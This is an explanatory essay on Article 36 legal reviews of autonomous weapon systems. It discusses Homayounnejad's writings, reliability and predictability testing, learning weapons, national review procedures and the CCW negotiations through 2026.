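# Maziar Homayounnejad on Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons under Article 36

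## The duty to review new weapons and Homayounnejad's work on it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check new weapons against international law. The Protocol, a 1977 treaty in force since December 1978, protects victims of wars between states and contains much of the written law on how armed forces may fight. Lawyers call this law international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict. Each state carries out its own check, known as an Article 36 review, and no international body approves the result.

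The duty has drawn new interest because of autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. In November 2012 the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report against such weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher recount in *Out of the loop* that the report set off a debate among lawyers over whether armed forces may take people out of lethal targeting decisions. States have discussed the same question in Geneva since 2014.

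Maziar Homayounnejad joined this debate as a doctoral researcher at the Dickson Poon School of Law, King's College London, working mainly on autonomous weapon systems and the law of armed conflict. In 2017 he posted *Ensuring Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems Comply with International Humanitarian Law* on SSRN, a repository for working papers. A year later he contributed a chapter on fully autonomous weapons and the rule of distinction in attack to a book on unmanned weapons, Casey-Maslen, Homayounnejad and colleagues (2018), *Drones and other unmanned weapons systems under international law*. Judging by their titles, both works concern how to secure compliance with the law, which is also the practical question in an Article 36 review. He also wrote a King's College London paper on drone swarms, which he summarised for the blog Opinio Juris in 2018 (Homayounnejad, in *Drone Swarming and the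 Explosive Remnants of War*). In the summary he discusses treaties on explosive munitions but not weapons reviews. For Lawfire, a blog at Duke University, he wrote about the precautions that attackers owe to civilians (Homayounnejad, in *Precautions in (Autonomous) Attack*).

### The text of Article 36

Article 36 binds each "High Contracting Party", meaning each state that has joined the Protocol. More than 170 states have joined, but the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan are among those that have not. A state can review its weapons without being a party. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that the United States already had a review mechanism in 1974, three years before the Protocol.

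It is less clear whether non-parties must do so. The duty would bind them only under customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Chengeta (2017), in *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36*, considers custom and treaty separately as possible grounds for the duty. An argument for a customary duty might start from the bans on certain weapons that already apply to every state, since a government can hardly comply with those bans without examining the weapons it buys. But custom depends on state practice, and Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe state practice in reviewing weapons as limited.

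The duty arises in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. A state that designs its own weapons must review them at the study stage, when there may be only a concept and a list of requirements, and again as prototypes and test results arrive. A state that imports a finished weapon must review it at acquisition. The exporter's review does not discharge the importer's duty, because Article 36 refers to the rules "applicable to the High Contracting Party" and two states seldom have the same treaty commitments. A party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may not adopt a cluster bomb, even if its supplier is outside the convention and could lawfully build it. Whether a weapon is "new" also depends on the state acquiring it, so a missile that has been in service elsewhere for forty years is new to an army buying it for the first time.

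The early stages matter more than usual for an autonomous weapon system, because its designers decide then how it will recognise a target. A lawyer who first sees the system when the contract is ready to sign has little chance of changing that.

Article 36 applies to "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" but defines none of these terms. Lawyers commonly take "means" to cover weapons and the equipment that delivers and directs them, and "method" to cover how forces use them. On this reading, a review of an armed drone covers the aircraft and its sensors as well as the missile, and a new tactic for using the drone may need its own review.

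Chengeta asked in his title whether autonomous weapon systems come under Article 36 at all. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2015) had already read the article as requiring a review of all new weapons, means and methods, autonomous ones "like any other". The article's wording supports SIPRI's reading, because a machine that selects and attacks targets is at least a means of warfare. It also resembles a method to the extent that its software contains instructions on how to search and when to strike. Someone who doubts that a review is an adequate response to such a machine can still accept that the state must carry one out.

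The state must then determine whether the law would prohibit use of the weapon "in some or all circumstances". If the law would prohibit it in all circumstances, the state may not use the weapon. Prohibition in some circumstances is harder to assess, because a person can misuse almost anything. A 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, limits the inquiry to a weapon's normal or expected use. The reviewer must ask where and against what the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and whether any part of that intended use would break a rule.

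A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), for example, forbids its parties to attack a military objective with air-dropped incendiary bombs if the objective lies within a concentration of civilians. A party to that protocol could approve such a bomb for use against an isolated depot, on condition that crews never drop it on a depot in a town. Sanders and Copeland likewise think a review of autonomous weapons can either stop an inherently unlawful system or restrict a system's use in circumstances where it cannot "predictably and reliably" comply with humanitarian law.

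The article sets out no procedure for reaching these findings. Article 36 (2016), a British advocacy group named after the provision, points out that states need not make their reviews available to anyone. Two governments could in principle buy the same autonomous weapon, reach opposite conclusions about it, and never learn that they disagreed.

### Weapons law and targeting law

Humanitarian law restricts both weapons themselves and how people use them. Weapons law is the set of rules that make a weapon unlawful regardless of who uses it or what the target is. It includes treaties against particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and two general prohibitions. One forbids weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The other forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons. Under Article 51 of the Protocol, these are weapons that an attacker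 cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

Targeting law governs particular attacks. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty of precautions, in Article 57, requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying that the target is military.

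An ordinary infantry rifle shows the difference between the two bodies of law. A soldier can aim it at one person and harm few others, so a reviewer will have no objection to it under weapons law. If the soldier then shoots a farmer in his field, the killing violates distinction, but it gives no reason to review the rifle again. In wars between its parties, an 1899 declaration prohibits bullets designed to expand in the human body. That objection is to the ammunition itself, so it holds even when the soldier fires at an enemy combatant. A conventional review covers the rifle and the bullets, while training and orders govern the soldier's choice of target, with a court martial if those fail.

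Schmitt and Thurnher apply this division to autonomous weapons and say that some might be unlawful as such, while others would be unlawful only in particular uses. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) goes further and argues that distinction regulates uses of weapons and has little to do with weapons as such. On this view, distinction can limit when, where and under what restrictions armed forces deploy autonomous weapons, but it cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

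### When the weapon selects the target

The rifle is easy to review because it does nothing until someone chooses a target and pulls the trigger. An autonomous weapon system makes part of that choice itself. An imaginary munition, for example, circles over an area in search of mobile air-defence vehicles. Engineers have given it a target profile, a description of how such vehicles appear to its sensors. A commander picks the area and the hour and launches it. Its software then compares what the sensors detect with the profile, and the munition dives when the match is close enough. ICRC (2026) stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon in general does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

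Compliance with each of the main targeting rules depends partly on decisions that engineers made long before the attack. For distinction, the important decision is how closely an object must match the intended target before the munition strikes it. A looser match means the munition will find more air-defence vehicles but also hit more lorries that look like them, while a stricter match reduces both. For proportionality, a bus parked beside the target may make the attack unlawful, but the munition will not take the bus into account unless its designers equipped it to do so. If they did not, the commander has to choose a place and time where buses are unlikely.

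Precautions raise a further problem, because Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A person or some function of the machine must be able to notice this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may operate without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. In those conditions, the attack can be cancelled only if the designers built that ability into the system.

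A reviewer can examine all of these features before any commander uses the weapon, whereas a soldier's judgement could never be examined in advance. Article 36 does not confine the review to weapons law. Under the article, a reviewer must determine whether use of the weapon would be prohibited "by this Protocol or by any other rule of international law", and the Protocol includes the targeting rules in Articles 51 and 57. A reviewer of rifles could leave targeting law aside mainly because so little in a rifle was relevant to it.

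Several writers have reached this conclusion in different ways. Copeland's book, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes that a review cover weapons law and whichever targeting rules the weapon's autonomous functions engage. For the munition above, reviewers would ask whether its warhead is lawful and also test how well it tells vehicles apart, to assess compliance with the rule of distinction. A doctoral thesis, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (2020), proposes instead that lawyers interpret weapons law flexibly enough to account for a weapon's autonomy. The ICRC takes a stricter view of some weapons that use machine learning. If machine learning lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, so that users cannot understand or predict what it will do, the ICRC considers the weapon potentially indiscriminate by nature. Such a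 weapon would fail a review under weapons law, however carefully users chose where and when to use it.

Targeting law is difficult to include in a weapons review because proportionality and precautions depend on the circumstances of each attack. A reviewer cannot know whether there will be a civilian bus near the target, but can find out how the weapon behaves when there is one and attach conditions to its use accordingly. The commander still has to judge the particular attack. This fits the ICRC's position that people must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute, and cannot hand that determination to a machine.

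A separate question is how much of the work leading up to the judgement a machine may do. According to SIPRI (2023), states seem to agree that existing law allows people to use autonomous functions to support, inform and implement aspects of the judgements that targeting law requires, and it is widely agreed that there are limits. States have found it harder to agree on what those limits are. SIPRI (2021) described the type and degree of human–machine interaction that the law requires as a central element of the dispute between them.

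Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, helps make that dispute more concrete. He argues that people and systems select targets in stages, progressively narrowing a pool of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria, and that selection is not fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous system. In the example, the engineers narrowed the pool when they wrote the profile, the commander narrowed it again by choosing the area and the hour, and the munition made the final selection. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks autonomy removes human judgement from targeting altogether. It is a weaker answer to the ICRC, since the final selection determines whether the munition hits an air-defence vehicle or a lorry. Sari's stages are still useful to a reviewer, who can ask at each one who or what applies the legal criteria, and with what information.

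### Precautions as rules or as a principle

In the title of his Lawfire post, Homayounnejad asks whether the duty of precautions is "Mere Rules, or a Legal Principle?" The answer affects how far the duty extends when a machine takes part in an attack. The post summarizes research done at King's College London and South Texas College of Law.

Article 57 can support both readings. Its second paragraph lists measures that those who plan or decide upon an attack must take, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. Its first paragraph requires constant care to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. If precautions are only rules, a commander who has taken every listed measure, as far as feasible, has complied with the law. If they amount to a principle, the listed measures are applications of that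 principle, which would also guide conduct in situations the list does not fit. Autonomous attacks could well produce such situations, because states drafted the list in the 1970s for attacks in which people picked the targets.

The text of the first paragraph better supports a principle, because "military operations" is a wider term than "attacks". But an engineer who sets a matching threshold in peacetime is not obviously conducting a military operation, so even a general principle of constant care might not apply to the decision that most affects what the munition will hit.

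## What a review must show about predictability, reliability and learning

Homayounnejad discusses reliability in connection with drone swarms, and his concern is drones that fail to explode. He begins with an attack on 5 January 2018, when 13 makeshift drones carrying explosives flew at a Russian air base and a nearby naval base. Russia's defence ministry reported that its forces shot down seven and intercepted the other six electronically. He does not consider this a true swarm, because each drone appeared to operate independently. Drones in a true swarm would coordinate, for example by regrouping after losses, or by scattering to avoid detection and regathering just before they strike.

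A swarm works by sending more drones than the defenders can stop. Defenders will still bring many down, and any that fail to explode become explosive remnants of war, which can kill civilians long after the fighting. If defenders shot down 900 of 1,000 drones and a tenth of those failed to explode (an illustration that is not Homayounnejad's), residents would come home to 90 live charges. Homayounnejad points out that small drones can look like toy aeroplanes, so children may pick them up. He also warns that an arms race between swarms and counter-swarms could leave ever more unexploded drones on the ground.

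Article 9 of the CCW's Protocol V, which deals with explosive remnants, encourages states to make munitions more reliable, so that more of them explode as intended. These measures are voluntary, and nearly all the protocol's other provisions carry qualifications such as "where feasible". Homayounnejad argues that swarming drones may justify a narrow reading of those qualifications, because their satellite navigation, sensors and radio links could handle much of the recording and transmission of data. Some of these features make a drone more expensive, so he thinks the law may have to require them. He finds a possible basis in the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the CCW's Amended Protocol II for requiring integrated diagnostics, self-destruction and self-deactivation, and detectability. A drone with these features could monitor its own condition and destroy or disarm itself after a failed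 attack, and clearance teams could find it more easily.

A reviewer could ask about each of these features while the drone is still a design. They all concern the reliability of the munition, meaning whether the charge goes off when it should and is harmless afterwards. A drone whose charge works perfectly could still fly into an ambulance. Reliability in choosing targets needs separate evidence, and Homayounnejad does not discuss in the article how to obtain it.

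### Predictability and reliability

A weapon can be reliable without being predictable, and vice versa. Reliability is how often a system performs its intended function without failure under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in a given setting and what effects it will have.

Suppose the imaginary munition that circles in search of air-defence vehicles has a camera that cannot see through fog. Anyone who knows this can foresee that it will miss most of its targets on a foggy morning, so in fog it is predictable but unreliable. Suppose instead that its software is a neural network that picked the right vehicle in 990 of 1,000 trials, and that its engineers cannot explain the ten errors. The munition is then reliable under the conditions of the trials but unpredictable, because nobody can foresee when it will go wrong or what it will hit.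 Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that without a sound technical explanation, a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement".

A reviewer needs evidence of both reliability and predictability. Reliability affects how often an attack hits the commander's intended target. Predictability matters for proportionality, because a commander can hardly weigh the expected harm to civilians without some idea of what the weapon will do.

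Nathan Wood, who writes on military ethics, describes a case that is harder to classify. An anti-radiation missile destroys radars and jammers by homing in on the strongest radio source in its field of view, and it generally cannot distinguish military sources from civilian ones. If a crew fires it where both are transmitting, it may well hit a civilian source. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who used the missile there, because the missile behaved as it always does.

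Whether the missile was reliable depends on how one states its function. It succeeded if its function was to hit the strongest emitter, but failed if it was to destroy enemy radars. Engineers deal with this ambiguity by verifying that a system meets its specification and validating that the specification suits the intended use. The missile would pass verification anywhere but fail validation for use near a civilian airport.

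### From intended use to a legal finding

The evidence for a review has to start with a statement of the weapon's intended use, because nobody can validate the weapon without one. For the circling munition, a useful statement would be more specific than "hunting air-defence vehicles" and would name the types of vehicle, the terrain, the seasons and weather, the amount of civilian traffic, how long the munition may search, and what the enemy is likely to do to deceive it.

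Engineers then turn the statement into a specification, a list of requirements that they can test. They can't test "must distinguish launchers from lorries", but they can test "must mistake no more than one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher, in daylight, at 800 metres". The specification should also cover legal duties. If the munition must be able to abandon a dive when its target turns out to be civilian, the specification should state how late in the dive this must still be possible. Omissions at this stage are hard to catch later, because a munition that can't recognise buses can still pass every test if the specification doesn't require it to recognise them.

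Simulation lets engineers fly thousands of missions cheaply, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a sensor failing above a crowded road. But the software will look better than it is if the simulated world is easier than the real one, for example because its vehicles are cleaner and better lit. Field trials with real vehicles, smoke and jamming therefore test the simulation as well as the weapon. If the field results are much worse than the simulated ones, the reviewer should also trust the simulation less for conditions that nobody has tried in the field.

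Buchan warns that incomplete, synthetic or biased training data can make a system behave unpredictably in new surroundings. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the training data contained, and whether the test data came from the same collection, in which case they probably have the same gaps. He also discusses deliberate deception, in which an enemy might alter the appearance of a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport vehicle. Trials under ordinary conditions reveal little about this danger, because an enemy will search for the cases they missed, so testers have to try to fool the system themselves.

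The legal finding should reflect how the weapon's results vary with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the conditions in which it is accurate. As *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* explains, a reviewer can also specify corrective action that would let a rejected weapon pass a later review, or call for special training or rules of engagement.

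In Buchan's view, the technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to confine the system to defensive tasks or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the state cannot field the system. Crews must also be able to meet any condition the reviewer sets. For example, limiting a munition that circles for six hours to good weather is of little use unless the forecast is good for all six hours.

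### How much testing is enough

The following calculation, which is not Homayounnejad's, illustrates how much trials can establish. If a munition completes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 1%. A weapon with a 1% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 trials without failing, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper bound p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

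These bounds hold only for the conditions the testers sampled. Three hundred flights over a desert in summer do not establish a bound for a town in winter. If the testers divide the flights equally between desert, forest and town, the bound for each setting is about 3%. The trials must also be independent. Thirty passes over the same ten lorries in one afternoon provide much less information than 300 separate trials.

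The second calculation concerns a classifier, the part of the software that classifies the vehicles the sensors have found. It flags 95% of military vehicles as military, but also 1% of civilian ones. In an area with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it will flag on average 9.5 of the military vehicles and 9.9 of the civilian ones, so only about 49% of its flags will be correct. In an area with 500 vehicles of each kind, about 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

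A reviewer who sees only the 95% and the 1% would therefore miss what matters most for distinction in a busy area, which is the share of the weapon's flags that are correct. One remedy is a condition that keeps the weapon away from heavy civilian traffic, and another is a better classifier. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of civilian vehicles, about 91% of its flags in the busy area would be correct. But to establish a rate that low, testers would need to show it about 3,000 independently sampled civilian vehicles without a single false flag.

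The law sets no minimum figure for a weapon's reliability. McFarland and Assaad (2023), in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, report several standards for people who judge whether a target is lawful, including "reasonable belief", from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, and "reasonable certainty", which at least two states have used in their rules of engagement. It is unclear whether such standards can apply to a machine. Some commentators want machines to perform at least as well as a trained operator, while others would base the required reliability on how a failure affects compliance with the rule in question. The second approach fits the calculations better, because a munition that overlooks 1% of launchers wastes some of the army's munitions, while one that flags 1% of civilian lorries may kill the drivers.

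### The user's share in reliability

Wood argues that reliability depends on the system, the task and the user together, so he rejects a general reliability score. A rifle that seldom jams in a laboratory will jam more often in a forest, and more often still in a swamp or a sandy desert. Yet a marine who keeps sand out of the breech may achieve more with it in the desert than a novice would in the laboratory. Wood concludes that reliability assessments are unlikely to justify blanket claims about autonomous weapons.

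The classifier example supports his point about the task and the setting, since the same software was right half the time in one area and nearly always in another. His emphasis on users also helps with predictability, because an engineer can often foresee what a complex system will do when a layperson cannot. The commander has to judge the attack, so a review must show more than that the designer could have predicted the result.

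The rifle is a poor guide to what a user can do after launch, though, because the marine can clear the breech between shots. The munition's crew can maintain it well and choose the area and time carefully, but once it is out of contact, even a skilled crew cannot stop it diving on a lorry behind a hill. Reviewers also approve weapons before they know who will use them. They can partly solve this by running trials with ordinary crews instead of the manufacturer's staff, and by requiring a certain level of training as a condition of approval.

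Wood also answers the worry about opaque software by comparing the software to combat dogs and human soldiers, who can be highly reliable even though their inner workings are just as hidden. But one dog's mistake is little evidence about other dogs, whereas if one munition mistakes a certain model of lorry for a launcher, every munition running the same software is liable to do so too. An error that the trials missed can therefore recur throughout an arsenal.

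### Learning, retraining and updates

All this evidence is about the version of the weapon that engineers tested. After retraining or a software update, the weapon a commander launches may behave differently. A model retrained to recognise a new launcher may become worse at recognising an old one, and even a new camera driver can change the images that the classifier receives. Engineers can rely on 3,000 failure-free trials of the old version as evidence about the new one only to the extent that they can show the change did not affect what the trials measured.

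When people retrain or update a system, they change it at a known time and can test the result before releasing it. But a system that learns in use changes its behaviour after fielding in response to data it encounters in operation, and two munitions that were identical can come to behave differently.

Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes "new" again, and needs another review, if someone materially changes it. Modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks would require a new review, but making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not. Buchan also thinks another review is needed when the state's legal obligations change, but he rejects the view that states must review AI weapons continuously throughout their lives. The US Army applies a similar test to changes made in the field. According to the Lieber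 Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

The simplest way to keep a review's finding valid is to freeze the model, so that it learns only during development. The weapon in the field is then the one that was tested. But its performance can still fall if the enemy paints its launchers differently or civilians start driving surplus army lorries. Buchan's test would not clearly require a new review in that case, since neither the weapon nor the law has changed. The conditions attached to the first approval therefore have to cover such changes, for example by limiting use to the vehicle types and surroundings that the testers sampled.

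A state can also allow some learning within set bounds. McFarland and Assaad distinguish optimisation, in which a system gets better at pursuing a fixed goal, from more extensive changes to its behaviour. For example, a weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle is still doing what the reviewer approved. They argue that optimisation needs no further review unless it increases the risk of unlawful behaviour. The weapon must not learn to engage targets closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if doing so would destroy more targets.

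The reviewer then has to examine the bounds instead of every behaviour that might develop within them. This is easiest with a physical limit, such as a maximum range or a closed area. A minimum distance from civilians is harder to guarantee, because the weapon can keep to it only if it recognises civilians. If the recognition software itself learns, the bound may shift without anyone changing it.

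The remaining option is to repeat the review. McFarland and Assaad describe growing support for reviews after deployment but see a legal difficulty, because Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield. If lawyers examine a learned behaviour only at the next scheduled review, the weapon may already have used it in combat. Each review must therefore cover how the weapon behaves now and any behaviour it could reasonably acquire before the next one. This requires limits on what the weapon can learn, since nobody can forecast the behaviour of a system that is free to learn anything.

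Reviewers may also be unable to reach weapons in a combat zone, and in a large force each unit may have learned something different. The Lieber Institute argues that the US Army's centralised reviews already cannot keep pace with changes that soldiers make in the field. McFarland and Assaad mention research on systems that would report their own learning, so that users could tell when a new review might be due. Buchan's test would need something similar. Engineers can ask a lawyer whether a change they make to a weapon is material, but someone has to monitor the weapon to notice changes it makes to itself.

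Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think that a weapon able to learn in real time and potentially alter its own program almost certainly could not undergo the necessary testing, and that deploying one would breach Article 36 and the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Their concern about testing is statistically sound where learning is unrestricted, because each change to the weapon makes earlier trials less informative. But they read Article 36 too strictly. They object that nobody could ensure that the use of such a weapon would not be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", but the article requires the state only to determine whether it would be. If the weapon's use would be prohibited only in some circumstances, the state can still field it within limits. For example, a gun that adjusts its aim within a fixed range could plausibly pass review if its use were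 restricted to a closed stretch of sea.

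## Reviews in state practice and in the Geneva talks

Article 36 leaves each government to decide who should judge the evidence about a weapon and who may overrule that judgment. Only a few governments have published their arrangements.

### Three national procedures

The US Department of Defense has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, although the United States never joined Additional Protocol I. Lawyers in each military department review the weapons that their department acquires. Autonomous weapons also come under Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

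Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review at each stage. Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior approval for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

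The directive also partly addresses the problem of a weapon that stays the same while its surroundings change. A version of an approved weapon may have to go back to senior officials if its algorithms, targets, intended surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved. If an enemy repaints its launchers, the weapon might therefore need a new approval, even though Buchan's test would not clearly require a new legal review. But the directive is department policy, which the department can change.

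Sweden also began reviewing weapons in 1974. The government appoints a delegation that includes lawyers, officers, doctors and weapons engineers. The military authorities must notify the delegation of weapons they plan to acquire or modify. If the delegation objects to a weapon, it can urge the authority to change the design, choose another weapon or restrict its use. The authority can appeal to the government.

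In the United Kingdom, serving military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre in Shrivenham conduct the reviews. The ministry described the process in a 2016 booklet, *UK Weapon Reviews*, but does not publish the reviews themselves.

Sweden's arrangement looks best suited to autonomous weapons because engineers help make the decision. Without engineers on the panel, a lawyer may have to ask the project team, which wants the weapon approved, what an error rate means.

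Nobody has a complete count of the states that conduct reviews, because Article 36 does not require them to report. In April 2016 the campaign group Article 36 counted six that had outlined their procedures in the talks on autonomous weapons, far fewer than had joined the Protocol. Other states may review weapons without saying so.

### Does custom bind the other states?

In September 2026, Ukraine's delegate told the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none. He called reviews an "emerging standard of international law". These remarks come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

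The evidence supports little more than calling a duty on all states to review weapons "emerging". The United States has conducted reviews for half a century, but it may have done so as a matter of policy rather than legal duty. And if parties to the Protocol neglect a duty they have accepted in writing, their conduct is weak evidence that the same duty binds states outside it.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international experts of the law on cyber operations, takes a middle position. Under its rules, every state must ensure that the cyber weapons it acquires or uses comply with the law that binds it, but only the Protocol's parties must carry out the review that Article 36 describes. Applying the same approach to other weapons would narrow the dispute to whether a state outside the Protocol breaks the law by skipping the review. A state that uses an inherently indiscriminate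 weapon breaks the law whether or not it reviewed the weapon first.

On 4 September 2026, the delegate of Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, told the expert group that her country could accept the word "must" in a draft paragraph on legal reviews, but only as a reference to each state's own obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, she added that this acceptance did not acknowledge a settled rule of customary law. Lawyers who want to prove such a rule will find it hard to cite Türkiye's agreement to the paragraph as support.

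### The talks up to 2019

The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. They held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). At the second meeting, in April 2015, the group Article 36 (2015) complained that few states complied with the review duty, that reviews lacked transparency and that states had no common standard for them.

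In December 2016 the parties replaced the informal meetings with the Group of Governmental Experts. The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017 and concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a working paper on weapons review mechanisms to that meeting.

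Homayounnejad wrote a post for Opinio Juris about the same meeting. His drone-swarm article followed on 19 March 2018, three weeks before the group's second session. The states had so far agreed on little beyond their general conclusions from November. In the article, he looks to existing treaties, including one of the CCW's protocols, for a basis for requiring safety features such as self-deactivation.

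Rules of this kind would regulate swarms without forbidding them. They would also depend on national reviews, though Homayounnejad does not make that connection. Someone would have to check that a drone disarms itself, and a party to Additional Protocol I would naturally do so during its Article 36 review.

SIPRI organised an event on reviews at the April 2018 session. The Swedish defence researcher Martin Hagström argued there that an autonomous weapon cannot be perfectly predictable, and that reviews should rely on extensive testing and competent operators. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, the audience discussed the impossibility of legal reviews "in situ", where the weapon is in use.

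In 2019 the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's parties adopted that November. Principle (e) repeats most of Article 36 but begins "In accordance with States' obligations under international law". That phrase let states outside the Protocol accept the principle without taking on the Protocol's duty, and in 2026 the United States was still proposing to reuse the wording.

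### Are national reviews enough?

According to Human Rights Watch (2021), the debate had come to focus by the end of 2021 on whether existing humanitarian law is adequate for autonomous weapons. Russia says it is. In September 2026 its delegate told a meeting preparing for the CCW's next review conference that Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

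The munition that seeks out air-defence vehicles illustrates Austria's concern. One state's reviewers might accept that it mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a launcher, while another state's might allow only one in 1,000. Both states could have complied with Article 36. If the first state's munition hits a lorry, outsiders who cannot see the review will struggle to find out whether its reviewers overlooked the danger or knew about it and judged it acceptable.

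The group Article 36 and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have looked for remedies in other regulatory regimes. Their options include publishing some review results, giving independent bodies a role in enforcement, making political leaders accountable for the outcome, and reviewing a weapon again when new evidence of harm appears. Repeat reviews would be especially useful for autonomous weapons, because their errors can recur throughout an arsenal.

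Defenders of national reviews can reply that states may learn from each other without publishing their findings. The United Kingdom told the expert group in September 2026 that voluntarily sharing practice could build international confidence in the standards states apply. This is plausible for review methods. An army has good reason to hide the range at which its munition starts confusing lorries with launchers, because an enemy could exploit it, but much less reason to hide how many trials its reviewers require or whether engineers take part in the decision.

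But a state with poor reviews has little incentive to describe them, and some states want firm limits on what they share. Türkiye stated that nothing in the group's report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Without the data, an outsider may not be able to check whether the tests covered the right conditions, even if the state fully describes its method.

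A second reply is that a treaty would need reviews too. The expert group's draft of December 2025 would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit in an attack as the law requires. The draft does not provide for international inspectors, so each state would have to review its own weapons to find out whether the prohibition covers them.

That is a good reason to keep reviews, but it does little to show that a treaty is unnecessary. A treaty would help more if its rules were precise. Two reviewers can easily disagree about whether a weapon allows "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase from the draft. They would have less to disagree about under the ban on autonomous weapons that target people proposed by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Munitions built to attack vehicles have visibly different target profiles from those built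 to attack soldiers.

### From "should" to "must" in the draft text

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the expert group the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could thus be a binding protocol or a non-binding declaration.

Part of the 18 December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers what states should do before deploying a weapon and throughout its life. They should conduct legal reviews, and the draft encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. They should also review any modification that significantly changes how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. Testing should include realistic simulations.

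At a discussion of this draft, some participants objected to the word "should" and argued that legal reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks. By the time the group met for its final session on 31 August 2026, the paragraph on reviews used "must", qualified by "as appropriate" and "in accordance with their obligations under international law".

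The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had also brought the paragraph closer to the wording of Article 36. The United Nations transcript of the debate shows that states still disagreed. The United States objected to "must" and to extending reviews across a weapon's whole life, since Article 36 names only certain stages. It also wanted to restore the word "new". Türkiye objected to borrowing language from a treaty it had not joined. Peru, by contrast, asked the chair to delete "as appropriate" so that nobody could read it as weakening existing duties.

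States disagreed more over modifications, which matter most for weapons that run on software. The chair's draft called for reviewing changes with a "substantial" impact on targeting functions or anticipated effects. Russia wanted to delete the provision, arguing that the idea of a legal review already covers such changes. Pakistan, also outside the Protocol, wanted to keep it, saying it mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. The United Kingdom preferred "material" to "substantial" because reviewers know that term better.

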